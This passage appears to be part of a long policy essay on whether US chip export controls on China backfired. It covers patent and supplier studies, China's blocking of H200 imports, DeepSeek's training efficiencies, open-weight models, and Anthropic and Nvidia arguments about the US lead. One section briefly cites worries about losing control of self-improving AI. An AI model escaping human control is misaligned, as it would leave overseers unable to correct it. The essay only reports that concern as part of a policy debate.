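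The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Designated firms without such partners, if anything, applied for more patents than before. Cao and colleagues also found that firms with large stocks of earlier patents suffered less. Chinese firms in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned fields patented modestly more, while those in fields that use the sanctioned technology patented less.

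These findings partly support both sides. Losing American colleagues hurts a firm that relied on them, as defenders of the controls would expect. The gain in the supplying fields fits the backfire argument, under which companies such as Naura should benefit by selling to firms that can no longer buy American goods.

An earlier Chinese study also found harm. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, by Yu, Wang and Zhang, examined companies on China's stock markets from 2010 to 2017 and concluded that controls reduced innovation in the short term, partly by lowering the quality of imported products. State-owned firms and firms that relied heavily on imports suffered most. But the data end before the bans on ZTE and Huawei, so they cannot show the change of attitude that those bans supposedly caused.

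Studies of later years mostly find no harm, and some find gains. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* examines companies listed on the mainland stock markets from 2017 to 2022 and finds that designation raised patent applications and research spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that designated manufacturers' research intensity rose by 16.58 per cent in the following year, partly because of government subsidies. But Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched designated firms with similar ones over 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending or research intensity.

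The 16.58 per cent increase in research intensity does not necessarily mean that firms spent more on research. Research intensity is usually research spending as a share of revenue, so it rises when revenue falls. A firm that kept its research budget unchanged and lost 14 per cent of its sales would show about the same increase. Subsidies also make the figure harder to interpret, because a firm has a reason to report more research when the government is paying for it.

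Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of invention. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technology fields under American restrictions with other fields. Chinese applications for American patents fell by 9 to 40 per cent, while applications by Chinese inventors in China did not fall significantly. A company that expects to lose its American customers has less reason to patent in the United States, even if it invents as much as before.

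Tariffs are another possible cause of the changes in patenting. The United States began raising them in 2018, the same year it started designating many more Chinese firms. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence*, found that Chinese firms more exposed to those tariffs filed fewer patents. Some of the harm found in studies of the Entity List may therefore come from export sales lost to tariffs. Cao and colleagues compare firms within the same sector and year, which removes the effect of tariffs on a whole sector but not differences in how tariffs affect firms within it.

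The biggest difficulty is that all these studies compare two groups of Chinese firms, whereas the backfire argument is about Chinese industry as a whole. Suppose the ban on Huawei frightened every Chinese technology company into patenting more. Designated firms, which have also lost their American partners, raise their patenting by 20 per cent, and the others raise theirs by 30 per cent. A study comparing the two groups would report that designation reduced patenting by about 8 per cent, even though patenting had risen in both.

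YMTC shows that this could easily happen. It assigned hundreds of employees to remove American equipment about three years before its own designation, so a study of those years would have counted it among the unaffected firms. A study could also overstate the effect of the controls. If the government moved subsidies from other firms to designated ones, the study would show a gain for the designated firms even if China gained nothing overall.

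None of these studies has data from after 2022 either, so they barely cover the nationwide controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The 2007 study and the World Bank paper are the most useful. Together, they suggest that firms try to innovate when they lose foreign goods, but find it harder to succeed if they also lose foreign colleagues.

### What customers and suppliers did

The backfire argument claims that Chinese firms changed whom they bought from, and data on supply relationships measure this more directly than patents do. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) used a commercial database of these relationships that runs to the third quarter of 2023. They linked 92 restricted Chinese entities to their American suppliers and compared both groups with similar firms unaffected by the restrictions.

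The restricted Chinese firms dropped American suppliers and took on Chinese ones. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, so they seem to have replaced the Americans roughly one for one. Companies outside the United States that already sold to the restricted firms earned more revenue afterwards. Some of the lost American business therefore went to Europe and other parts of Asia and did not help build up Chinese suppliers.

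The database provides little information about quality. It counts relationships, mostly from public filings and company announcements, and a Chinese supplier of simple cables counts as much as an American supplier of advanced processors. The study shows that restricted firms turned to Chinese suppliers because of the controls, but not whether the parts they got were equally good.

In the weeks around the announcement that a customer faced restrictions, American suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to what would be expected from the market's movements. This cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across 156 suppliers. Their revenue later fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent relative to similar firms, though they did not significantly cut capital spending. In the three years after a restriction, they did not replace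 the lost Chinese customers with customers in the United States or allied countries.

The suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that faced no restrictions. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more of those relationships and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones with Chinese firms. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared future controls or worried that a customer would pass restricted goods on. This is direct evidence that the controls affected Chinese firms that were not designated, which makes comparisons between designated firms and the rest harder to trust.

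CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?* replies to one of the study's co-authors, Marco Macchiavelli. It accepts that controls reduce American firms' sales but argues that the firms' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. On this view, losing a sale to Huawei does less damage than helping China develop substitutes that displace American products around the world. The argument is persuasive if the sale would have helped China build a competitor, but less so if the Chinese customer turned to a local supplier because it had lost the American one, which the study suggests often happened.

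### Chinese science before October 2022

A longer record of Chinese invention helps in judging what China would have done under open trade, because it shows which way China was already heading. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, studied 6.7 million Chinese invention patents. They translated the titles and summaries into English, picked out scientific phrases, and searched for the same phrases in earlier research papers. They credited each phrase to the countries whose scientists wrote those papers.

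Chinese papers' share of the science behind Chinese patents rose from 1 per cent in 2000 to 26 per cent by 2025, while the share from American papers fell from 32 per cent to 17 per cent. China's share overtook the American share in 2021, the year before the nationwide chip controls. By 2025, China's share was also larger in semiconductors and AI, although the United States kept a small and shrinking lead in high-performance computing.

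China's share had been rising since 2000, well before the United States designated Huawei in 2019. The crossing came two years after that designation, so the earlier restrictions may have contributed to the change, but a trend that long owes more to the growth of Chinese universities and research budgets. It suggests that Chinese technology would also have improved quickly under open trade, so the example's 20 per cent growth looks rather low for the open-trade path. Raising that figure weakens the claim that the controls backfired.

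Chen and Esposito conclude instead that American restrictions on access to science are losing their effect because China needs American science less. They base this on where the ideas used in patents first appeared. Among ideas that were less than ten years old when a patent used them, the share that first appeared in China rose from 7 to 46 per cent between 2000 and 2025, while the American share fell from 21 to 12 per cent. Among older ideas, the United States still led China by 41 per cent to 3 per cent, but those ideas are already published, so Washington cannot withdraw them.

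The conclusion about China's self-reliance applies much better to published science than to chipmaking machines. Published papers do not contain the practical knowledge needed to build an EUV machine, so China could be the largest single source of the science behind its own chip patents and still be unable to replace ASML. Even in science, China's self-reliance is relative, since 57 per cent of the science behind those patents came from neither China nor the United States.

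### When stricter controls backfire

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a game-theoretic model of how strict export controls should be, published the same year by Jiho Yoon and co-authors. In the model, controls that are too strict speed up the rival's own innovation, while those that are too loose let it keep getting round them. Controls work best when enforcement is carefully calibrated and the exporting firms can afford to comply.

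This conflicts with Gregory Allen's argument against half measures. Another model, by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, also supports strict controls. Crosignani and colleagues cite its finding that comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could leave Americans better off when the model allows for technology passing from one country to the other. Models of this kind show which outcomes are possible, but whether a given control is too strict depends on how quickly the rival can replace the particular goods, which modellers have to assume or estimate from other sources.

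Suppose a Chinese chipmaker would lose $100 million if its American supplier stopped selling to it, and that using a Chinese machine instead costs an extra $10 million in spoiled wafers. Switching makes sense if the chance of a cut-off is above 10 per cent. Before 2018 the manager might have put that chance at 2 per cent and kept buying American. If the ZTE ban raised the estimate to 20 per cent, the firm would switch even though nobody had restricted it.

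Fear of being cut off has less effect on what chipmakers buy when China can't yet make the goods. If no Chinese firm sells a usable EUV machine, a chipmaker can't switch to one, although fear may lead the government to pay for developing it. Strict controls on etching machines are therefore more likely to backfire than strict controls on EUV machines. A threat to cut off goods is most likely to backfire when the rival can nearly make them itself, because its firms then have a domestic alternative as well as a reason to switch.

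The same calculation suggests that lifting a control may not undo its effects. After a few years of practice, the Chinese machine might cost the firm only $4 million extra. The firm would then return to the American supplier only if it put the chance of another cut-off below 4 per cent. A government that bans a product in April and allows it again in July is unlikely to persuade the firm that the risk is that low.

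### What happened when the United States offered chips again

The American decisions to allow sales to China of the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 that December were a partial test of whether the controls were the main reason China was making its own AI chips. If they were, relaxing them should have weakened that effort. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the H20 decision on roughly those grounds.

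The Chinese government stopped most of the chips from arriving. It had effectively blocked H20 sales from about August 2025, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. In early January 2026 it reportedly asked technology companies to pause plans to buy the H200 (Carroll 2026, *Nvidia's chips are back in China?*). Later that month, officials told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted, and told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as research with universities.

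Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia's H200 imports, sources say* reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, when Nvidia had roughly 700,000 in stock. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so the orders came to at least two million H100s' worth of computing power. The earlier estimate of what China lost assumed that it would have bought a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, or 2.3 million H100s' worth, which is close to what the companies ordered. Buyers often over-order when a product is scarce, but the orders suggest that the assumption was reasonable.

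In year four of the invented example, China's own output under controls is about half of what it would have imported under open trade. The actual ratio in 2026 seems to have been similar, as Chinese firms were making the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s and had tried to order about two million. The match may be luck, and it doesn't show whether the example's growth rates are realistic.

Buyers later told Nvidia that they could not complete their orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking H200 purchases*. Lutnick now argued that Beijing was keeping the chips out to steer investment towards domestic chipmakers such as Huawei. If he was right, the Chinese government had seen the danger in the dependence he had hoped to exploit, and had acted to prevent it.

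In July 2026 Beijing relaxed its position a little. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of H200s. Each company had to say how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might be under 200,000. That was less than half of what the companies had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training AI models and still meant to become self-sufficient.

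Few H200 chips had arrived by late summer. Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, even though Washington had licensed more buyers. In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) carried a Reuters report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Those two deliveries together were about 1 per cent of the original orders. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that the American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that they had to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them.

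Domestic investment does not appear to have slowed in response. Toolmakers' sales kept rising in the first half of 2026, and YMTC and CXMT were still planning new plants. But this is weak evidence of what a real reopening would do. Shipments of 20,000 chips took almost no business from Huawei. The United States had also kept its controls on equipment and high-bandwidth memory, so the toolmakers' customers still had the same reasons to buy Chinese equipment.

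### Which explanations survive

The test is evidence against the idea that China would stop building its own chip industry once the United States was willing to sell it good chips. Two explanations for China's effort to build its own industry remain, and they differ on whether the controls ever made a difference.

On one account, China's drive to make its own chips never depended on the controls. China already had a chip fund and a plan to replace ASML, and a government with those aims would protect its chipmakers whatever Washington did. But Beijing did not keep Nvidia's chips out before the controls, when China was one of the company's main markets. A defender of this account could reply that China then had few AI chips of its own to protect, and that it would have restricted imports as soon as it had more.

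On the other account, the controls caused a change that lifting them does not undo. Huawei gained customers it would not otherwise have had, and Beijing now has an industry that cheap imports could damage. Chinese officials also learned that American supplies can stop without warning, and Washington's reversals over the H20 reinforced that lesson. This account better explains why Beijing let the chips in before 2022 and kept them out in 2026.

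The timing makes the second account somewhat more likely for government policy, but both can be partly true. The government may have always wanted its own industry and become willing to pay much more for it after the controls. HotHardware's *China Allegedly Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports* also raises the possibility that the refusal was meant to strengthen Beijing's bargaining position. The limited approvals in July fit that explanation and a chip shortage equally well.

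Chinese AI companies behaved differently from their government. After more than three years of controls and much official encouragement to buy Chinese chips, they tried to order two million American ones as soon as Washington allowed it. The controls had not given them a lasting preference for Huawei, and they would probably go back to Nvidia if both governments let them. Chipmakers may be harder to win back, because a factory that has spent years adjusting its process to a Naura machine would need time and money to change again.

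On either account, offering China more H200s would do little to slow Huawei, because Beijing decides how many enter the country and has set the number low enough to protect Huawei. Most of the chips that enter will go to AI developers whose needs Huawei cannot meet. The United States would relieve the shortage its controls created without recovering the dependence Lutnick hoped to preserve.

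## Whether scarce chips held back or improved Chinese AI

Chinese AI companies tried to order two million American chips as soon as Washington allowed it, so they evidently thought more chips would help them. Yet some of them had already built strong models with far fewer chips than their American rivals. A model's quality depends on training methods and data as well as computing power. The US controls could therefore strengthen Huawei's chip business while weakening Chinese AI models, or hold back Chinese chipmaking with little effect on the models.

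Some people argue, usually citing DeepSeek, that the shortage made Chinese models better. A company with plenty of chips can often improve a model by running a larger training job, while a company without them has to look for a method that needs less computing power. If that method remains useful once chips are plentiful, Chinese developers will have learned something because of the controls that American developers had less reason to learn.

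### What DeepSeek did with the H800

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to comply with the 2022 rules.

V3 is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and use eight of them for each word or fragment of a word. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at a time. This saves a lot of computation, but the experts sit on different chips, which have to exchange large amounts of data. DeepSeek's technical papers describe how its engineers kept that traffic from slowing the training.

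1. They avoided splitting a single calculation between chips in the same server, because that needs the fast links the H800 lacks.
2. They let each word fragment go to experts on at most four servers.
3. They arranged the work so that a chip calculates on one batch of text while it sends the results of another, and reserved 20 of its 132 processing units for moving data.
4. They did most calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the data and roughly doubles the speed. They kept the parts most sensitive to rounding errors at higher precision.

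V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours to train. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which puts the cost at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and failed experiments. Meta had used 30.8 million hours on H100s, eleven times as many, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. V3 beat that model on most of the tests DeepSeek reported.

DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 attempted maths and coding problems many times, and the training reinforced the attempts that reached correct answers. Developers had often trained a second large model to judge how promising each attempt was. DeepSeek instead compared each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. DeepSeek put the cost of this stage at $294,000. R1 came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first well-known model of this kind.

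### Which methods needed a shortage

Most of these savings would be just as welcome to a company with all the H100s it could afford.

| Method | What it saves | Would it pay off with plentiful H100s? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Calculation | Yes. Google researchers were using it at large scale by 2021 |
| 8-bit training | Time and memory | Yes. The American company Inflection did it on 5,000 H100s in 2023 |
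| Compressed attention, 2024 | Memory for earlier text, which fell by 93 per cent compared with DeepSeek's previous large model | Yes |
| Sparse attention, 2025 | Calculation on long texts, because the model looks back at only part of them | Yes |
| Limiting and hiding traffic between servers | Waiting time | Mostly. Servers full of H100s have the same problem |
| Not splitting calculations within a server | Traffic on the H800's slow links | Much less |

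Only the last method is mainly a response to the export rules. The two attention methods reduce either the memory needed or the amount of data read from it. Memory capacity and speed have become scarce relative to processing power everywhere. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the 16-bit processing speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory have taken more than three years to double.

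Plentiful chips may make efficiency methods more valuable. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too. If both sides adopt a method that doubles efficiency, the proportional American advantage in effective computing power stays the same, but it grows if the method works better at larger scale.

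Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly what one should have expected. By his estimate, the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, and V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. At that rate, matching a model's performance eight months later should cost about 40 per cent as much. Amodei supports strict chip controls and competes with DeepSeek, so he had reasons to play down its achievement. But other companies had already used the same methods, which supports his argument.

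DeepSeek also had more chips than the story suggests. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 A100s before the 2022 controls. Slower links between chips and an uncertain supply probably made DeepSeek's engineers work harder on efficiency, and they did some of that work exceptionally well. But they would probably have used these methods even if they had been able to buy H100s.

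### The controls and China's open-weight models

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have all released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) connects this openness to American pressure. It argues that developers who might lose access to foreign chips or models have more use for a model they can keep, alter and run on whatever hardware they have.

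For their main test, Jin and colleagues counted how often developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, copied projects related to large language models in the weeks around four American policy events. These were the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which mostly subsidises American chipmaking, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among developers they assigned to China and by 0.012 among those they assigned to the United States. The difference is one extra copy a week for every seven or eight projects.

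They assigned developers to a country by the time of day, counting anything up to the hour beginning at 17:00 as Chinese and anything later as American. If those hours are in universal time, as GitHub's public records are, the "Chinese" group includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York.

Other events in these periods could also have increased copying. The study measures changes from the week before each policy event, and the week before the October 2022 controls was a national holiday in China, so Chinese programmers would have copied more projects anyway when they returned to work. Jin and colleagues also compare AI projects with other software, which should remove the holiday effect if it was the same for both, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 don't include that correction. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, three and a half weeks after that month's controls,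 and developers had good reason to copy it with or without them.

The study also finds that Chinese researchers published more on efficiency after 2022, relative to American ones. But it compares the number of efficiency papers, not their share of each country's AI research. Suppose China publishes 100 such papers a quarter and the United States 80. If all Chinese AI research doubles and all American AI research grows by half, the gap rises from 20 papers to 80, even though neither country has changed its priorities.

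Jin and colleagues claim only an association, and they acknowledge that both governments encouraged open-source AI before the chip controls. Their evidence is consistent with the controls having made open models more attractive to Chinese programmers. But it does little to explain why companies released such models, since copying a project is a different decision from publishing one, and many of the copied projects were American.

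Companies have reasons besides a chip shortage to release their models openly. Meta did so with Llama although it had one of the world's largest collections of Nvidia chips. A Chinese start-up can use open weights to win foreign customers who would never send their data to a Chinese server. The shortage may still matter, because a company without enough chips to serve those customers can let them run the model on their own hardware. Open release would then be partly a consequence of the export controls, but also a way of coping with the handicap they impose.

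### What Chinese developers lack

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their training methods and use of data were each about half as efficient. DeepSeek's V3 model came out five months later and may have closed much of that gap, but Liang did not regard the shortage as an advantage.

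In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to using less computing power in training than the leading closed models. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent at most. He said that serving customers took most of his team's computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote a great deal to research on its next generation of models. Developers who want subsidies or imports have some motive to complain about a shortage of computing power, but their attempts to order H200 chips suggest that the complaints were sincere.

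Chinese chips have not easily replaced Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train the successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips after officials encouraged it to use them. The training kept failing, even with a team of Huawei engineers in the office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, kept the Ascends for running the model, and missed its planned May launch. American export controls caused this delay only indirectly, because DeepSeek still had Nvidia chips and tried Huawei's because Beijing had encouraged it to. Huawei's software may have improved since then.

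### How much Moonshot relies on chips abroad

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models, which are among the strongest open-weight models in the world. Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were decisive in developing Kimi K3, according to a report by The Information summarised in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted chips have also reached China itself. If an H100 and its share of the servers and cooling draw about 1.4 kilowatts, that is enough power for roughly a million H100s, far more than the known smuggling cases would suggest.

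These chips weaken the argument that scarcity produced good Chinese models, since some of the best models came from companies that had found a way around the scarcity. They also weaken the argument that chip controls cannot slow Chinese AI, because progress under leaky controls is weak evidence of what would happen under tight ones.

The data-centre rule of November 2026 may be a better test. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and that this gap is expected to stretch to a year or more if the company loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027, according to KIberblick.

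A slower release schedule would widen the average gap with American models even if each new Kimi model were as close to them on release as the last. Suppose a new model is four months behind when it comes out and falls one month further behind every month until its successor arrives. It would be seven months behind on average if releases were six months apart, and ten months behind if they were twelve months apart.

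The forecast comes from unnamed people and depends on Moonshot losing all access, which may not happen because the rule does not ban all rentals. Moonshot could also find a Chinese or unlicensed supplier.

Safeguards against distillation, as well as scarce chips, are holding these companies back. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Many Chinese developers have relied on it, but OpenAI and Anthropic have become much better at stopping it. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot has begun using other American companies' models instead. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and a source told The Business Times that the delay was due partly to the safeguards. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027, but it took effect too late to have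 caused the original delay.

Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and says that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. The scarcity argument predicts this kind of efficiency gain. But Z.ai is still trying to train GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, so it doesn't seem to regard the more efficient design as a substitute for more computing power.

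### How far behind Chinese models are

In January 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and American models on an index that combines many tests. Since 2023, the best Chinese model had trailed the best American one by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

More recent estimates are similar but less rigorous. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, puts the American lead in late November at three to six months and expects it to grow to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also says the new restrictions could leave China up to nine months behind. Parekh is a technology commentator and Ahmed a journalist, and their figures are judgements rather than test results. An estimate of about half a year for the current lead seems reasonable, give or take several months.

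That comparison covers only released models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, reports scores Anthropic published for its own models on a version of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, and a model it was using internally in November scored 186.3. Its internal models had gained 10.5 points since August, or 3.5 a month, and at that rate the unreleased model was about two months ahead of the released one. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but outsiders don't know how good they are.

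A six-month lag is also a larger gap in points than it used to be. Between June 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic's Sonnet models gained 10.5 points, or about 1.3 a month, so a six-month lag equaled about 8 points. At the pace of late 2026, it equals 21. If American progress keeps speeding up, Chinese developers have to speed up as well to stay the same number of months behind.

### Algorithms, experiments and the value of denial

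Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is mainly about how AI companies could slow down together, but its argument also bears on export controls. According to 机器之心's summary, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, often far fewer. Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

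OpenAI's models illustrate the first part of the argument. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. Most of that improvement came from what OpenAI did afterwards, especially reinforcement learning, the kind of training DeepSeek used for R1.

A training run of 10^26 operations is well within China's means, and no realistic chip control could stop it from doing a few of them. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second and might sustain 40 per cent of that in training, so the run would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 H100s working for three months. Huawei's AI chips for 2026 have the rated computing power of 880,000 H100s, so under 4 per cent of them would be enough if they worked as well as Nvidia's. DeepSeek's V3 needed only about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth as many as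 a 10^26 run.

*backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) draws a similar conclusion about international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. A reply points out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models but not all, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10^26 operations. A large Chinese company could still reach several times that amount.

But the final training run is a small part of what an AI company does with its chips. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that went to serving customers, but some paid for experiments, which is how companies find better algorithms.

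Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this process:

progress in algorithms ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Under this formula, a company with as many good researchers as its rival but a tenth of the computing power would improve its algorithms at 35 per cent of the rival's speed. To keep up, it would need 6.6 times as much research labour. AI systems, which also run on chips, now do a growing part of that labour. The exponents are rough estimates, and the formula leaves out what a company can learn from others.

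That omission matters a great deal for China. Finding a good method may take hundreds of experiments, most of which fail, but a competitor who reads about it or sees what the finished model can do may need only a few. R1 followed o1 by four months. Algorithms also spread through departing employees and distillation, which export rules on hardware don't prevent. Fast algorithmic progress therefore makes a chip shortage easier to bear for a country content to follow closely.

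A chip shortage hurts a country more if it wants to lead. A leader has nobody to copy, so its companies would have to run the failed experiments themselves. They would also find it hard to discover the kind of methods Davidson describes, which show their value only in large runs. Chip controls are therefore better suited to stopping China from taking the lead than to keeping it far behind.

How far Chinese developers fall behind depends partly on how much they can learn from American companies. When DeepSeek could study published research and distil the best American models, it needed relatively few chips to stay close. As American companies keep more of their methods secret and block distillation, Chinese developers have to find out more for themselves, and each missing chip sets them back further. Much of the effect of US chip controls may therefore depend on what these companies decide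 to protect.

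## Whether the US lead in computing power is a closing window, and who is closing it

German generals thought in 1914 that they had until 1917 before Russia became too strong. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a similar deadline for the United States, arguing that the country has only a limited time to turn its advantage in chips into a lasting lead in AI and should tighten export controls while it can. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that denying China chips will cause the United States to lose its advantage by pushing China to build its own industry. Both think Washington could lose the advantage through its own policy, but they disagree about whether selling chips to China or withholding them would cause the loss.

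### Why Anthropic thinks time is short

Anthropic expects AI powerful enough to transform the economy and the military balance by 2028. It describes two scenarios for that year. In the first, Washington has stopped chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres and made it harder for them to distil American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Washington has left these routes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind, roughly as they are now.

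Anthropic doesn't expect Chinese chipmakers to catch up. It cites a forecast that Huawei's output of computing power will fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027, and concludes that the gap is probably widening. A state whose lead is growing has no window in Van Evera's sense. But Anthropic thinks time is running out before AI starts to improve itself. Because research on better algorithms needs chips, a lead held when that process takes off might grow by itself, while chips bought five years later might make little difference.

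In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that this has begun, and that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He wants AI companies to slow down, because another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of losing control of them. The essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The two requests go together because the United States can slow down safely only if China is far enough behind. Amodei would therefore use part of the American lead to make AI safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also proposes working with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls".

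The importance of the US lead largely depends on whether self-improving AI would give the leading country a decisive advantage or would spread gradually, which Rhodium Group calls the fundamental question in the dispute. If it spreads gradually, a lead in 2028 would bring a few years of advantage, and the strength of China's chip industry in the 2030s would matter more. DeepSeek's quick release of a rival to OpenAI's o1 suggests that followers can catch up, but no one has yet seen how fast a fully automated research programme would widen the lead.

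Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, doubt that the United States can lock in its lead. They rate the United States and its partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, but rate China as equal in AI models, ahead in energy, and dominant in raw materials and connected devices. A country could be well ahead in chips and still be weaker at using AI.

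Anthropic also answers the claim that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. It says there is little evidence that Chinese firms will challenge the American lead in computing power, and points out that Made in China 2025 and the Big Fund came years before the controls. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. The charge has some force here, because Anthropic doesn't discuss the customers that the controls brought to Huawei and Naura.

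Anthropic would also gain commercially from strict controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. The controls might also make the chips it uses cheaper. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that manufacturing capacity for AI chips is limited, so every chip that goes to China is one fewer for American companies. This includes even the older H200, which uses the same scarce capacity as newer chips.

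### Nvidia's reply

Huang made his case at length in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the controls had "accelerated their chip industry" and forced Chinese AI developers to use Chinese chips. He also said Nvidia had lost its large share of the Chinese market. Six months earlier, he had said that share fell from 95 per cent to zero (Ma, 2025, *Nvidia went from 95% market share in China to 0%*).

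Huang's most distinctive argument is that American policy could help Huawei create an export market for its chips. By his estimate, half of all AI developers are in China, and they publish more open models than anyone else. Those models run best on Nvidia's chips because their developers use Nvidia's software. If the developers had to use Huawei's software instead, their models might run best on Huawei's chips, which would give companies in India or Africa that download the models a reason to buy those chips. Huang thinks much the same thing happened in telecommunications equipment, where the United States no longer has a major supplier.

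Patel objected that Huang could not claim both that Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips were better and that China would manage just as well without Nvidia. Huang replied that buyers without a better choice take the only one they have. That reply makes sense, because if Chinese companies prefer Nvidia and buy from Huawei only when they must, Huawei grows because of the export controls.

It is harder to accept Huang's other claim, that China already has all the computing power it needs because it can run large numbers of older chips on cheap electricity. Chinese companies would hardly have ordered two million H200s if they had enough computing power. Cheap electricity is also little use without chips, and Huawei produces only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

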